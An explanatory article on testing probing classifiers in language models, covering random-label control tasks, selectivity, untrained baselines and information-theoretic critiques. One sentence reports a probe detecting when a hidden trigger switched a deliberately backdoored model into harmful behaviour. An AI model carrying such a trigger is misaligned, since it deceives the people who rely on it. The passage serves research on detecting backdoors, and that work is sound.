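# Random-Label Controls, Control Items and Double Dissociation as Tests of Probes in Language Models

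## What a probe is and why its accuracy is ambiguous

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from the internal activity of a neural network that has processed the text. The property may be grammatical, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, or concern content, such as whether a statement is true. Researchers have fitted such classifiers to word vectors since about 2015, according to Belinkov's critical review of the method, *Probing Classifiers* (2021). In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), Alain and Bengio fitted them to every layer of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers, which take a reading without disturbing what they measure.

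A trained network is a very large collection of unlabeled numbers. Probes are appealing because they turn some of these numbers into a score for a property that people have a name for. But a high score has at least four possible explanations, and researchers usually want to establish only one of them.

### From a statement to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A series of layers then processes these vectors, each layer computing a new vector for every token. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed it with statements such as "The city of Paris is in France."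 They used the activation at the final full stop because, in this kind of model, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last activation can reflect the whole statement.

To build a truth probe, an experimenter first freezes the network, so that its weights stay fixed from then on. The experimenter runs the statements through it, stores one activation for each, and attaches a label: 1 for true, 0 for false. Most of these labelled activations go into fitting a classifier, and the rest stay aside for testing. Poulis and colleagues subtract the average training activation from each activation and fit a linear probe,

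$$p(y=1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the centred activation, $w$ is a list of 4,096 weights, and $\sigma$ converts the weighted sum $w \cdot h$ into a probability. Fitting means adjusting $w$ until the probe gives high probability to the correct labels. Since $w$ has as many entries as an activation, it defines a direction in activation space, and a statement's score is how far its activation lies along that direction. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) also find a direction using a method that needs less computation. They subtract the average activation of the false statements from the average activation of the true ones.

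Some properties have more than two values. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags a word carries, and their linear probe is

$$y \sim \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

The matrix $A$ produces one weighted sum per tag, $b$ shifts the sums, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. Their one-hidden-layer probe puts a step in between:

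$$y \sim \mathrm{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 h))$$

where $g$ sets negative numbers to zero (the formula leaves out the constant shifts). That small bend matters a good deal. If an activation carries the city and the country as separate ingredients, no single weighted sum can express "this city goes with that country", whereas a hidden layer can. It also makes the probe much bigger. With 1,000 hidden units, Hewitt and Liang's default, a probe on a 4,096-number activation has over four million weights.

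Even the linear probe, with 4,096 weights, can typically fit any labels, including random ones, on up to roughly 4,096 statements. Its accuracy on its own training data can therefore be misleading, so experimenters test it on held-out statements. Held-out statements can be new to different degrees. If the training data contains statements about Paris, another statement about Paris is less new than one about a city that never appeared in training.

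Accuracy, the share of held-out statements that the probe classifies correctly, depends on where the experimenter puts the cut-off between "true" and "false". Many papers therefore report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a random true statement scores above a random false one. Suppose three true statements score 2.1, 0.8 and 0.3, and two false ones score 0.5 and −1.0. The true statement scores higher in five of the six true–false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. A value near 0 means that the probe separates the two groups well but gives the false statements the higher scores.

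### Four explanations of a high score

Belinkov imagines a probe with a performance of 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The number alone is not enough to tell, as an example from *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) shows. Garg trained small transformers, the architecture behind language models, to pool the results of several scientific studies, and probed them for a quantity that the pooling requires. When the kind of data changed, the probe's $R^2$ (the share of variation it predicts, with 1 as perfect) fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The best possible score from the full input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the score available from a few simple inputs rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the range between those two limits before the change and 82% after it, so the drop in $R^2$ does not by itself show that the representation got worse.

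Limits like these show how far a score could rise, but they don't explain why it rose. Suppose the truth probe reaches an AUROC of 0.95 on held-out statements.

The network may encode truth, meaning that some component of the activation separates true statements from false ones because they are true or false. A system that only predicts text could plausibly learn this. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that if true statements tend to occur alongside other true statements, telling true from false helps to predict what comes next. Their one-layer toy transformer first memorised individual facts, then learned over a much longer stretch of training to separate true from false linearly. No single test establishes this explanation for a given probe, but it gains support as tests rule out other explanations.

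Alternatively, the probe may have learned the geography from its own training examples. Activations carry a lot of information about which words a statement contains. Marks and Tegmark noticed that activations at the last word sometimes cluster by that word, so that statements ending in "China" group together whether they are true or not. Given enough labelled examples, a flexible probe can use this information to learn that Paris goes with France, and then correctly reject a held-out statement that puts Paris in Australia. Held-out testing does not catch this, because the pairing generalises to new statements. Hewitt and Liang make the general point that if an activation preserves everything in the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. The probe's accuracy therefore depends on its own ability to learn as well as on what the activations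 contain. Even an untrained network can improve a probe's accuracy. In Alain and Bengio's digit-recognition network, the layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2% while the weights were still random. To test this explanation, the experimenter can use a control task, which retrains the probe on labels assigned at random to units such as word types and measures how well it predicts them, since no network could have encoded those labels in advance.

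A third possibility is that the network encodes a real property that is not truth but correlates with it in the data, most obviously how plausible the wording is. On Marks and Tegmark's city statements, truth correlates at 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text. When the same statements are negated, the correlation is −0.63, because "The city of Paris is not in France" is false even though Paris and France are closely associated. A probe that tracks this association would therefore do very well on the plain statements and badly on the negated ones, as the early-layer probes of Poulis and colleagues did.

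Random labels offer little protection against a nuisance attribute, a property distinct from the target but correlated with it, because even a simple probe that is poor at memorising can pick up an attribute the network encodes. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model that predicted which kind of response a prompt would draw. From layer 16 onward, it beat all 200 probes fitted to shuffled labels. Yet an identical probe on a small model that had never produced those responses still reached a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the two classes) of 0.72, against a peak of 0.866 for the large model. One kind of response came mostly from ambiguous prompts, and both models represent ambiguity, so both probes could have relied on it. The remaining margin comes from something in the large model, but that may only be a more detailed representation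 of the same prompt. To detect nuisance attributes, researchers can borrow control items and discriminant evidence from psychological testing. Control items are questions that the knowledge being tested cannot help to answer. Discriminant evidence shows that a score does not follow a different construct when the target is held fixed.

Finally, the network may encode truth but never use it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that such information may be "leftover" from earlier processing. A probe cannot show whether the network uses the information, because the experimenter fits the probe after the network has been trained, and the probe plays no part in producing the network's answers. To find out, experimenters have to damage the network and see what fails. They do this in lesion experiments by removing a component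 or a direction in the activations. The most demanding of these experiments look for a double dissociation, in which one kind of damage impairs the first task but not the second, and another kind impairs the second but not the first.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A score of 0.95 may result partly from encoded truth, partly from plausible wording and partly from the probe's own learning, so a test that shows one of them contributes does not rule out the others.

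### Decoding from the retina

Neuroscientists encountered this problem first. In the early 2000s they began training classifiers to tell from brain activity what a person was looking at. A strong enough classifier can identify an object from the activity of the retina, even though the retina does not recognise objects, so neuroscientists call the problem "decoding from the retina".

The reason is a theorem, the data-processing inequality. If $X \to Y \to Z$ is a chain in which each stage depends only on the one before it, then

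$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Processing can lose information about the world but cannot create it, so whatever a decoder could find late in the visual system was already present at the eye. Language models are no different. Poulis and colleagues also use statements such as "37 + 15 = 52", and everything one needs to judge that statement is in its characters. A probe that could add would score perfectly on the raw text, without any network.

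Later stages of processing put information into a more usable format. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion beside an image file listed as hexadecimal digits. The digits contain more information, but only the photograph would alert a person to danger. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, show how the choice of test data can reveal format. A linear decoder trained on responses to one picture of a cat and one of a dog should succeed on new recordings for the same two pictures anywhere from the retina upward, because the pictures differ. If it is tested on different cats and dogs, it should fail at the retina, where the response patterns for the two categories are too entangled for it to separate. The equivalent test for a truth probe holds out whole cities or topics instead of individual sentences.

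Many neuroscientists went further and took success with a linear decoder as evidence that a region represents the property, reasoning that a single downstream neuron could compute the same weighted sum. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call the inference from decoding to representation the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false. They say that linear classifiers, too, exploit any difference between conditions, whether or not the brain does. In one brain-imaging study that they cite, classifiers reached 86% accuracy in the primary visual cortex but 65% in area V5/MT+, the region that specialises in visual motion. They report that motion, too, was decoded more accurately from the primary visual cortex. In another study, shape category could be decoded from two regions, but the signal differed between correct and incorrect trials only in the lateral occipital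 cortex, which suggests that only this region's information guided people's answers.

Part of that case rests on brain scans being coarse, since each measurement combines the activity of many neurons. That problem doesn't apply to language models, where experimenters can read every activation exactly, but the classifier can still use any pattern in the activations that helps it predict the labels.

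### Predictable, usable, used

How much this matters depends on what the experimenter wants to know. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, list five goals for a probing study and argue that each needs its own kind of probe. Two of them, comparing rival sets of features and describing the geometry of a representation, matter less here. The other three correspond to claims that people easily confuse: that a property can be predicted from the activations, that later layers can use it, and that the network does use it.

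If the aim is prediction, any kind of probe will do, and more powerful probes are better. Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues argue in *Beyond linear regression* (2022) that a doctor who wants to predict from a scan whether mild cognitive impairment will become Alzheimer's disease has no reason to insist on a linear model. Safety monitoring can also need only prediction. Barez and colleagues describe a linear probe that detected, with an AUROC above 0.99, when a hidden trigger had switched a deliberately backdoored model into its harmful behaviour. For this purpose, it hardly matters whether the network uses the signal that the probe detects, provided that the signal still accompanies the behaviour in deployment. But successful prediction provides almost no information about mechanism, because a powerful enough probe can generally recover a property from every layer if it can recover it from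 one.

A probe that tests whether the network can use information must resemble what the next stage of the network could do. Researchers usually use linear probes, but Ivanova and colleagues observe that most transformations between layers in language models are nonlinear, so a linear probe may miss information that the next layer could easily extract. They suggest that researchers who restrict a probe should say why. Researchers can also measure how hard the information is to extract, rather than whether it can be extracted, by using description length, which is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, including the bits needed to encode the probe.

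No probe can show by itself that a network uses the information the probe finds. A probe can only locate a pattern of activity, such as one that correlates with truth. The experimenter must then remove or alter that pattern and check whether the network's behaviour changes as expected. Even a clear effect does not establish the mechanism. For example, removing part-of-speech information from an early layer would impair a network that processes parts of speech several layers later.

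## Retraining the probe on random labels

If a probe can learn geography from its own training examples, it should also be able to learn made-up facts. Retraining it on random labels tests this, since any accuracy above chance then comes from what the probe learned in training. The details of the test matter a lot, though, because almost any probe passes the most obvious version.

### Why a probe can fit noise

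Suppose an experimenter has $N$ activations of $d$ numbers each and labels every one by tossing a coin. A linear probe fits these labels perfectly if some weighted sum is positive for every item labelled 1 and negative for all the others. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many of the $2^N$ possible labellings a linear classifier can fit. His formula assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that no $d$ of them are linearly dependent:

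$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

The proof, which Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, sets out clearly, adds one point at a time. Take a labelling of the first $N$ points that some hyperplane separates. If one of the separating hyperplanes passes through the new point, a tiny shift puts that point on either side, so the old labelling gives rise to two new ones. Otherwise it gives rise to only one. Forcing a hyperplane through a particular point uses up one free weight, so $C(N,d-1)$ labellings double, and

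$$C(N+1,d) = C(N,d) + C(N,d-1)$$

For example, the four corners of a square can be labelled with two classes in 16 ways. A line that can lie anywhere in the plane has three free parameters, so the formula gives $2(1+3+3) = 14$ labellings that a line can produce. The other two put one pair of diagonally opposite corners in one class and the remaining pair in the other.

When there are no more items than weights, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and Cover's formula gives $2^N$, the number of possible labellings. A linear probe on 4,096-number activations can therefore fit any labelling of 2,000 training statements. The chance that a perfect fit to random labels exists falls sharply around two items per weight. For this probe, it is about 98% for 8,000 items, exactly 50% for 8,192, and about 1% for 8,400.

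Fitting random labels doesn't help a probe predict new ones. If a coin toss decides the label of a held-out statement, the training data contains no information about it, and any probe will be right half the time on average. Cover gives a geometric version of this argument. He calls a new point ambiguous if one hyperplane that fits the training data puts it in the first class and another puts it in the second. With 2,000 items in 4,096 dimensions, every new point is ambiguous. In high dimensions, a new point is almost certain to be ambiguous until the number of items reaches about twice the number of dimensions, which is also where perfect fits to random labels start to become rare.

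### Shuffling labels one item at a time

Many recent papers include this control, and their results match the theory. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports accuracies between 0.69 and 0.91 for three-way probes on 13 language models. When the labels were randomly shuffled, average accuracy fell to 0.332, almost exactly the one-in-three chance level. In *To See or To Please* (2026), probes fitted to random binary labels on 1,000 activations from each of three vision-language models did not exceed 0.53 accuracy at any layer.

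Retraining a probe on shuffled labels cannot show which property the original probe relied on, because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything else at once. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) covers probes that predict whether a model will answer a medical question correctly. Shuffling the labels lowered the AUROC from between 0.71 and 0.77 to a mean of 0.488, and the paper concludes that the probe reads correctness and no spurious structure. But the AUROC would have dropped in the same way if the probe had relied on the difficulty or length of the question.

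The control detects mistakes in the experiment itself, such as test items leaking into the training data or a wrong assumption about the chance level. It can also show how much choosing the best layer inflates a probe's score. In the medical study, the best layer under shuffled labels reached an AUROC of 0.622 in one case, so picking the best of many layers can make noise look like a weak signal. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the purpose of the shuffle more carefully, as testing whether the score depends on the match between labels and activations rather than on label balance or the fitting procedure. It also adds a classifier that uses only short strings of characters from the text, because shuffled labels cannot show whether surface wording would have been enough to predict the real labels.

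Retraining on random labels does not test whether the probe learned the task by itself. A truth probe trained on 2,000 distinct statements with shuffled labels scores 100% on its training data and 50% on held-out data. A probe with four million weights would also score 50%, and so would one that had learned all its geography from the training set. If accuracy on real labels is 95%, the difference is 45 points for any probe, so it adds no information to the 95%.

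### Random labels that recur

Hewitt and Liang solved this by assigning random labels to words instead of individual examples. Their control task for part-of-speech tagging relies on the distinction between a word type, such as the vocabulary entry "run", and its tokens, the occurrences of "run" in the text. The construction has four steps.

1. List every word type in the corpus.
2. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each type $v$, independently of all the others, and call it $C(v)$. Common tags come up more often, in proportion to their frequency in the real data.
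3. Relabel the corpus so that every token carries the tag of its type, whatever the context:

$$f_{\text{control}}(x_1,\dots,x_T) = (C(x_1),\dots,C(x_T))$$

4. Fit a new probe of the same design to the same activations with these labels, and test it on held-out sentences.

If "run" is randomly assigned the adjective tag, it keeps that tag in every training and test sentence. A probe can therefore label it correctly by recognising "run" in an activation and remembering its tag. Barez and colleagues describe control tasks as random labels assigned to inputs, which leaves out the essential requirement that each word always have the same label.

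Memorising can only help with words that occurred in training. If a share $q$ of the test tokens belong to such types, and guessing gets a share $c$ of the rest right, the highest accuracy that a probe can expect is

$$q + (1-q)\,c$$

With $q = 0.95$ and $c = 0.10$, for example, the ceiling is 95.5%. Hewitt and Liang then define

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

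A selective probe predicts parts of speech well but does badly at predicting labels randomly assigned to words. This makes it harder to attribute its success on parts of speech to memorising the label for each word.

They also built a control for a harder task, in which the probe has to find each word's grammatical parent in the sentence. They gave each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word, or to the last word. They couldn't assign each type a fixed position because sentences vary in length.

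### What the probes memorised

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers that take account of context. They trained their probes on about 40,000 sentences of the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated English corpus. With default settings, the accuracies on the first of the two layers were as follows, in percent:

| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
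| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Parent word, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Parent word, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Parent word, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

(The bilinear probe is the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words. The paper's running text gives its selectivity as 16.7, but that figure belongs to a version with dropout.)

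The linear probe and the probe with one hidden layer are almost equally accurate at part-of-speech tagging, so without the control an experimenter would have no reason to prefer either. The control shows that the probe with a hidden layer can memorise an arbitrary list of tags well enough to label 93% of tokens correctly, so its extra tenth of a point on part of speech is poor evidence of better access to grammar. The linear probe also memorises many of the arbitrary tags, getting 71% right.

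The two probes also make different mistakes. The one with a hidden layer is better at telling nouns from adjectives in phrases such as "rental equipment", but it often tags the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, when the Treebank treats it as singular. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe combines two separate cues, a final "-s" and being a name, into a category that the network may not represent. This hypothesis comes from reading through errors, but it gives a fairly concrete example of how a probe might learn a category instead of finding it in the network.

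The results for predicting parent words are less clear-cut. Adding a hidden layer improves accuracy on the real task by about three points over the bilinear probe, even though the larger probe's selectivity is slightly negative. Selectivity can be negative because the control task's three simple attachment rules are easier than English syntax. Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear probe may be unable to extract some syntactic information, and that a more flexible one is therefore sometimes the right choice.

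Hewitt and Liang tried six regularisation methods to see whether the usual remedy for overfitting could stop a probe from memorising while keeping it flexible. Dropout, the most popular method in probing papers, randomly switches off parts of the probe during training. It did not help on part of speech. With 40% dropout, the selectivity of the one-hidden-layer probe fell from 4.5 to 4.1, and its control accuracy rose. This makes sense because experimenters normally use dropout to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, and a memorised word list leaves little gap to narrow, since the same words turn up again in the test set.

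Making the probe smaller worked much better. With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, real accuracy fell only from 97.3 to 97.2, while control accuracy fell to 80.6 and selectivity rose to 16.6. Limiting the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10 raised its selectivity to 33.0 and lowered its accuracy by 0.2 points. Using fewer training sentences also helped on part of speech but greatly reduced accuracy on parent words, where penalising large weights was more useful. No method worked across a broad range of settings, so anyone who wants a selective probe with hidden layers has to search for settings that produce one.

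### What to randomise

Words are the natural unit for part-of-speech tagging because a word's identity is a strong clue to its tag. Other tasks have other shortcuts, so the unit should be whatever the probe could memorise to do well on the real task. It also has to occur in both the training and test data.

For the truth probe, the experimenter could assign each city a random country, so that Paris goes with Peru, and label a statement 1 if it matches these pairings. A probe that scores well on held-out statements about the same cities has learned the pairings from its training set, and it could have learned the real ones in the same way. If the experimenter holds out whole cities, accuracy on the random labels drops to chance. The control is then unnecessary, because memorised pairings don't help with the real labels either.

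Position is another possible unit. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, had two models reason step by step and copied the activation at each token of the reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They labelled each activation "recovering" if the immediate answer was correct and "failed" if it wasn't. A linear probe on LLaMA 3.1 8B predicted these labels with an average AUROC of 0.836 over 25 tasks. But activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often, so a probe might score well just by detecting an activation's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls for this.

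In the origin control, all activations at a given position get the same random label, so a probe can predict the label only by recognising the position. This probe reached an AUROC of 0.615. In the within-position control, the real labels are shuffled among questions at the same position, which leaves only each position's true success rate to predict. This probe reached 0.552. These scores show that position is partly readable from the activations but accounts for only a little of the original probe's 0.836. Shuffling the labels item by item would have given about 0.5 and shown neither of these things.

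The controls also expose a weak case. On a causal reasoning task, the probe for the other model, Qwen 2.5 7B, had an AUROC of 0.524. Its margin over the within-position control was still positive, at 0.042, but it did slightly worse than the origin control. (Mehrafarin and Konstas call these margins selectivity, although they subtract AUROCs rather than accuracies.)

A probe can memorise phrasing when an experimenter generates texts from templates. In an experiment described on a forum, a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, read about 4,000 simulated sessions of an agent logging in and out, and a probe predicted which of six states each session had reached. The probe was most accurate at the fourth layer. The experimenter then fitted probes to random labels that depended only on the phrasing of the transcript, and found that the high scores in early layers came partly from memorised templates. After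 that, the experimenter used the eighteenth layer, where accuracy was lower but easier to trust.

Some data have a structure that the random labels should preserve. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports on networks that track a changing state through a sequence, for example while reading nested brackets. Each sequence has one label per token, and the control swaps whole series of labels between sequences. On the bracket task, control accuracy stayed between 0.2415 and 0.2432, against a baseline of 0.2423 for guessing from position alone, while the real probes reached 1.000. Swapping whole series keeps the labels realistic, so the control gives a fair estimate of chance accuracy. It is a weak test of memorising, though, unless the same sequences reappear in the test data.

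Hewitt and Liang's control depends on the same item recurring with the same random label. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) likewise fixes one random answer, from A to D, for each of 191 questions about images. But each question supplies only one example, so its random answer never recurs and the control is an item-level shuffle. The random answers are also evenly spread, whereas 71 of the real ones are A. A probe that always answered A would score 37% on the real labels and about 25% on the control. It would have a selectivity of 12 points without using any information from its input. Hewitt and Liang avoid this by drawing the random tags in proportion to the frequencies of the real ones.

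Some tasks have no good unit for assigning random labels. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) built a word-type control for part-of-speech tagging in six languages, including Swahili, Hausa and isiXhosa. They could not do the same for classifying news articles by topic, because the label belongs to the whole text. Recognising names of people and places was also difficult, because a name can span several words and it was not obvious how to assign random behaviour to a span. For both tasks they used an untrained network instead.

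### The untrained network as a second control

An untrained network has random weights but the same architecture as the trained network, or a similar one. Experimenters probe it with the real labels. Words still produce distinctive activations, and some information about neighbouring words gets mixed in, so a probe can use this information even though the network has learned nothing. If a probe does equally well on the trained network, its accuracy there is no evidence that training taught the network the property.

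Hewitt and Liang included a baseline of this sort. It feeds ELMo's word vectors, which do come from training, through a context layer with random weights. For part of speech, they found:

| Activations | Linear: accuracy | Linear: selectivity | One hidden layer: accuracy | One hidden layer: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained context layer | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
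| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

ELMo's second layer has the highest selectivity of the three layers for part-of-speech tagging, although its accuracy is about the same as that of a layer with random weights, which would suggest that it has learned almost nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to how easily a probe can identify words in each layer. The untrained layer preserves word identities nearly intact, and a probe can get most tags right from those. Word identities are harder to recover from ELMo's second layer, so a probe that still reaches 96.6% must be relying on something else, presumably closer to grammatical category. They say that the same pattern holds for parent words, but there the bilinear probe's selectivity was slightly lower on the second layer (6.2) than on the first (6.7).

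Another way to separate trained from untrained networks is to remove test items that can be classified from memory. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 commonly used probing datasets. In the part-of-speech data from the Penn Treebank, a program that only memorises training items can classify 97% of the test items. In a dataset for dividing sentences into phrases, the figure is 90%. When they removed those items from the phrase data, the accuracy of a linear probe fell by 12% on BERT, a widely used language model, and by 25% on a copy of BERT with random weights. Accuracy fell more on the untrained network in 11 of the 17 datasets, and most of the exceptions had few memorisable items. The near-ties between trained and untrained networks that made people doubt probing therefore seem to be partly caused by the test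 data.

### Decoding a property that nobody needs

A probe can do better on a trained network than on an untrained one even when the network has no apparent reason to represent the property. The forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* describes such a case for the XOR of two yes-or-no properties, which is true when exactly one of them is true. If a network encodes only the two properties, along separate directions, the four combinations form a square. XOR gives opposite corners the same label, so no straight line can separate the two labels. A linear probe can then get at most three of the four corners right, or 75% if all the combinations are equally common.

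The post's author took statements about cities, half of them negated, put either "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each one, and fit linear probes to the fourteenth layer of LLaMA-2-13B. One probe was trained to predict whether a statement began with "Alice:" or contained "not", but not both. It was almost perfectly accurate on held-out statements, even though this feature seems useless for predicting text and the author had set out to show that such a probe would fail. Probes for other arbitrary pairs were also almost perfectly accurate, such as whether a text ended in "true" or "false" combined with whether it ended in "banana" or "shed".

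Activations might have so many dimensions that a probe can find almost anything in them by chance. To test this, the author shuffled the weights within LLaMA-2-13B, which destroys what the model learned but keeps the overall statistics of the weights. Probes could still tell "Alice" from "Bob" and detect "not", but the XOR probe no longer beat 75%. Chance and architecture alone therefore don't explain the XOR probe's earlier accuracy, and training contributes to it.

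That still doesn't show whether the network computes the XOR for a purpose. A commenter proposed that it arises from interference, in which the network represents "Alice" slightly differently when "not" is also present. If the difference is consistent, a probe can use it even if nothing in the network does. The effect may not be universal. Another commenter tried something similar with product reviews on a different model and got above 90% on the separate properties but no more than 75% on the XOR. In Pythia-70m, a very small model, the XOR score exceeded 75% only in the last layer at one point in training.

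The finding also suggests that linear probes are less restricted than their name implies. When two binary properties and their XOR each have a direction, a linear probe can compute all 16 possible labellings of the four combinations, including XOR and its negation, which it could not compute from the two properties' directions alone. How much a linear probe can learn by itself therefore depends partly on the network.

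The truth probe on the shuffled network scored below 50%, which a commenter found suspicious. This is probably because the dataset is small, with 1,500 plain statements and 1,500 negated ones. If the training portion contains more than its share of true statements about India, the test portion will contain more than its share of false ones, and a probe that learns the training pattern will be wrong more often than right. Chance performance on a small dataset can therefore be slightly below 50%, which may also explain why shuffled labels gave a mean AUROC of 0.488 in the medical study.

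### Where the two controls disagree

In Hewitt and Liang's results, one probe passes the untrained-baseline control but fails the random-label control. For parent words, the probe with one hidden layer scored 92.5% on ELMo's first layer and 86.5% on the untrained baseline, so training ELMo clearly made a difference. But the probe's selectivity on ELMo was −1.0, which means it could learn arbitrary attachment rules at least as well as real syntax. Much of the improvement might have come simply from ELMo keeping words more recognisable than the baseline did. This is a danger with deep networks because random layers can scramble their input. In the login experiment, probes on an untrained model did worse at deeper layers, so a trained network that only preserved the text would have beaten the untrained one.

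By contrast, the linear probe for part of speech has a selectivity of 20.6 on the untrained context layer, which would look respectable in most papers even though that layer has learned nothing. Word vectors alone carry enough information about grammatical category to produce a large gap between real and arbitrary tags. An experimenter who reported only selectivity could easily attribute that gap to the network's handling of context.

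Researchers disagree about what selectivity measures, and some prefer to measure description length instead. A bigger limitation for truth probes is that comparison with an untrained network is no better than random labels at detecting when a probe responds to an attribute correlated with truth. A probe that responds to plausible wording does better on a trained network than on an untrained one, because language models learn plausible wording from text.

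## Whether selectivity measures the probe, the representation or the effort

Hewitt and Liang's control relies on a distinction between a probe that reads a property from the activations and a probe that learns the task itself. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) called this a false dichotomy and argued that experimenters should always use the most accurate probe available, however complex. This is roughly the opposite of choosing a probe for its selectivity. Their critics replied with other ways to score a probe, and later experiments cast doubt on the idea that only the probe can learn a control task.

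### The case for the most accurate probe

Let $T$ be a word's part-of-speech tag and $R$ its activation. Pimentel and colleagues take the aim of probing to be estimating the mutual information between the two:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T\mid R)$$

The entropy $H(T)$ is the average number of bits needed to convey the tag to someone who knows only how common each tag is. $H(T\mid R)$ is the number still needed if that person also has the activation and makes perfect use of it. Nobody can compute this second term directly, because it depends on the true probabilities $p(T\mid R)$. A probe supplies an estimate of them, $q(T\mid R)$. Its cross-entropy, the average of $-\log_2 q$ for the correct tag, is

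$$H_q(T\mid R) = H(T\mid R) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average number of bits wasted by using $q$ instead of $p$. It is never negative, so

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T\mid R)$$

Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. For English, the tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits and the best probe on BERT had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits, so the activations carry at least about 3.4 bits of information about the tag. On this view, one measures the information by training a probe to do the task well.

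The argument then takes an awkward turn. The network computes $R$ from the sentence $S$, so by the data-processing inequality $I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$. But two different sentences will almost never produce exactly the same activation, because there are vastly more possible vectors than sentences (ignoring rounding). In principle, one could therefore recover the sentence from the activation, which means that the inequality also holds in the other direction:

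$$I(T;R) = I(T;S)$$

This is true of any network that keeps its inputs distinct, including one with random weights. Pimentel and colleagues accept that if mutual information is the target, looking for syntax in BERT's activations is "nonsensical", because the activations contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does.

### Control functions and gain

Instead of random labels, Pimentel and colleagues propose a baseline computed from the activation. A control function $c$ takes the activation and discards part of its information. Theirs discards the context and keeps a fixed vector for the word. The gain is the information that this throws away:

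$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T\mid c(R)) - H(T\mid R)$$

To estimate it, they train one probe on the activations and another on the fixed vectors, then subtract the first probe's cross-entropy from the second's. They did this for multilingual BERT in eleven languages, choosing the best of 50 probes each time. The fixed vectors came from fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. On part of speech, BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and by less than 9%. On dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between a word and its parent, BERT did better in every language, but by at most 12%.

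These percentages are shares of the total entropy $H(T)$, which makes BERT's contribution look small. The 12% comes from English, where the labels have an entropy of 4.48 bits. The fastText probe left 1.00 bit unexplained and the BERT probe left 0.45, so context removed more than half of the remaining uncertainty. BERT's gain also depends on the baseline. When the fixed vectors started out random, so that they initially identified only the word, BERT's gain on part of speech was between 7% and 31% in all eleven languages.

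BERT's estimated gain over fastText was negative in six languages, reaching −4.2% in Turkish. The true gain cannot be negative, because the activation determines the word. Pimentel and colleagues explain that with limited training data, the BERT probe fell further short of the ideal than the fastText probe did. So even the best of 50 probes partly measured how hard the information was to extract. They conclude that the field needs a rigorous definition of ease of extraction, but do not attempt one.

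They also ask why anyone should penalise memorisation, since learning a language involves memorising many words. That is a fair objection to treating selectivity as a goal in itself, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the network learned, because this memorising happens while the experimenter trains the probe.

### Two ways to get a low cross-entropy

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the dichotomy by rearranging the same equations:

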